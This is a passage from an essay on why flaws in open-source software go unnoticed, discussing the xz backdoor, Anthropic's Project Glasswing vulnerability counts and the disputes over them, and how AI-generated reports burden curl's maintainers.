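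Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of other software, not while reviewing xz. He noticed that remote logins to his machine took about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first affected release. By then the backdoored versions had reached test releases of several Linux systems, but few systems in everyday use.

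Raymond could fairly claim this as a success, since one of many users had the skill and curiosity to investigate a small delay, and the published code helped him find the cause. But he found the backdoor only because it slowed something down when he ran the software, and it would be rash to rely on the next one causing a delay.

### Old flaws that AI systems found

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic said many of the other flaws the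 model found were ten or twenty years old.

The number of flaws counted depends on who has checked them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers had fixes by then. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking people to trust figures whose details it wouldn't release.

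By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the vulnerabilities. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor VulnCheck, compared the 217 fixes that it found in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and also thought it was partly right and partly based on a misreading.

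Maintainers can also disagree with the finder about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic's scanning service sent the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the service itself rated 44 of them low in severity and one medium. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainers had assessed 34 of them, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirming six as low in severity. The share confirmed is far below the 91% that the security firms confirmed in May, but those firms were assessing flaws in other projects that the model had rated most serious.

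IBM and Red Hat said they had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Java libraries. This claim is harder to check because, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), they published no names, severity ratings or dates.

### What the old flaws reveal about earlier readers

A flaw's age shows how long it went unreported, but not how many people read the code in that time. Many experts may have studied the OpenBSD file and missed the flaw, or nobody may have opened it since 1999. OpenBSD's developers say they have audited their code for security holes since 1996, so it is less likely to have gone unread than OpenSSL's was.

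The FFmpeg case is evidence that the flaw was hard to find, at least for the tools that missed it. Such tools can't loaf, but they detect only certain kinds of failure, so a person reading the same line might have noticed the flaw.

Mozilla's experience with Firefox also suggests that ability matters. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Neither model had another reviewer to rely on. If Mozilla searched for about as long with both, the newer model must have been better at recognising flaws, but Anthropic doesn't say how long either search took.

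Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, emphasizes persistence more. He isn't surprised that decades-old software contains vulnerabilities, and thinks the change is that the new systems search for them tirelessly. If he is right, a competent person willing to read thousands of dull files could have found many of these flaws. Researchers could test this by giving human experts some of the files in which an AI system found old flaws, mixed with files that seem sound, and counting the flaws they find in a fixed time.

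Some of the flaws may already have been known. VulnCheck found several for which a fix seems to have come out before Anthropic reported them, and one in OpenSSL that AISLE, another security company, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. The published lists also contain only flaws the AI systems found, so they can't be used to estimate how many flaws both people and machines still miss.

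### Lack of readers, difficulty or reliance on others

A lack of readers best explains Heartbleed, and it made the xz backdoor much easier to introduce. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, and xz was maintained by one tired volunteer and the attacker. Social loafing explains little here, because most of the people around these projects had never taken on the task of reading the code.

OpenSSL's code may have had so few readers because people assumed that others had checked it. The project's fame made this easy to assume, and a company that built its business on OpenSSL might have paid for an audit if it had known how little attention the code was getting. But most companies use hundreds of open-source components and couldn't read them all even if they knew that nobody else had. Believing that someone else has checked may only make them more comfortable with not doing so. There is no direct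 evidence in the record of what the companies believed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The difficulty of spotting flaws explains more of the rest, including why some developers missed a flaw after a warning and why security experience helped in Chromium. It probably also played a part in the OpenBSD and FFmpeg cases. It makes the shortage of readers worse, because a project with fifty readers may have only one who would recognise a particular flaw.

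AI systems have shifted the shortage of attention from finding flaws to assessing reports of them. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that the reports curl receives from people using AI are typically accurate, though much too wordy, so the maintainers can't ignore them. Someone has to read each one and decide how serious it is. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes the key maintainers as overloaded and announces that from 26 October 2026 people should report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them.

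This is a new appeal to Raymond's crowd, and it could fail as the intercom experiment suggests, because each onlooker may leave a report to the others. curl could check for this with a test like Meta's, naming a volunteer for a random half of the reports. If the named volunteers respond no more often than the crowd does, the project has too few people with the time or skill to do the work.
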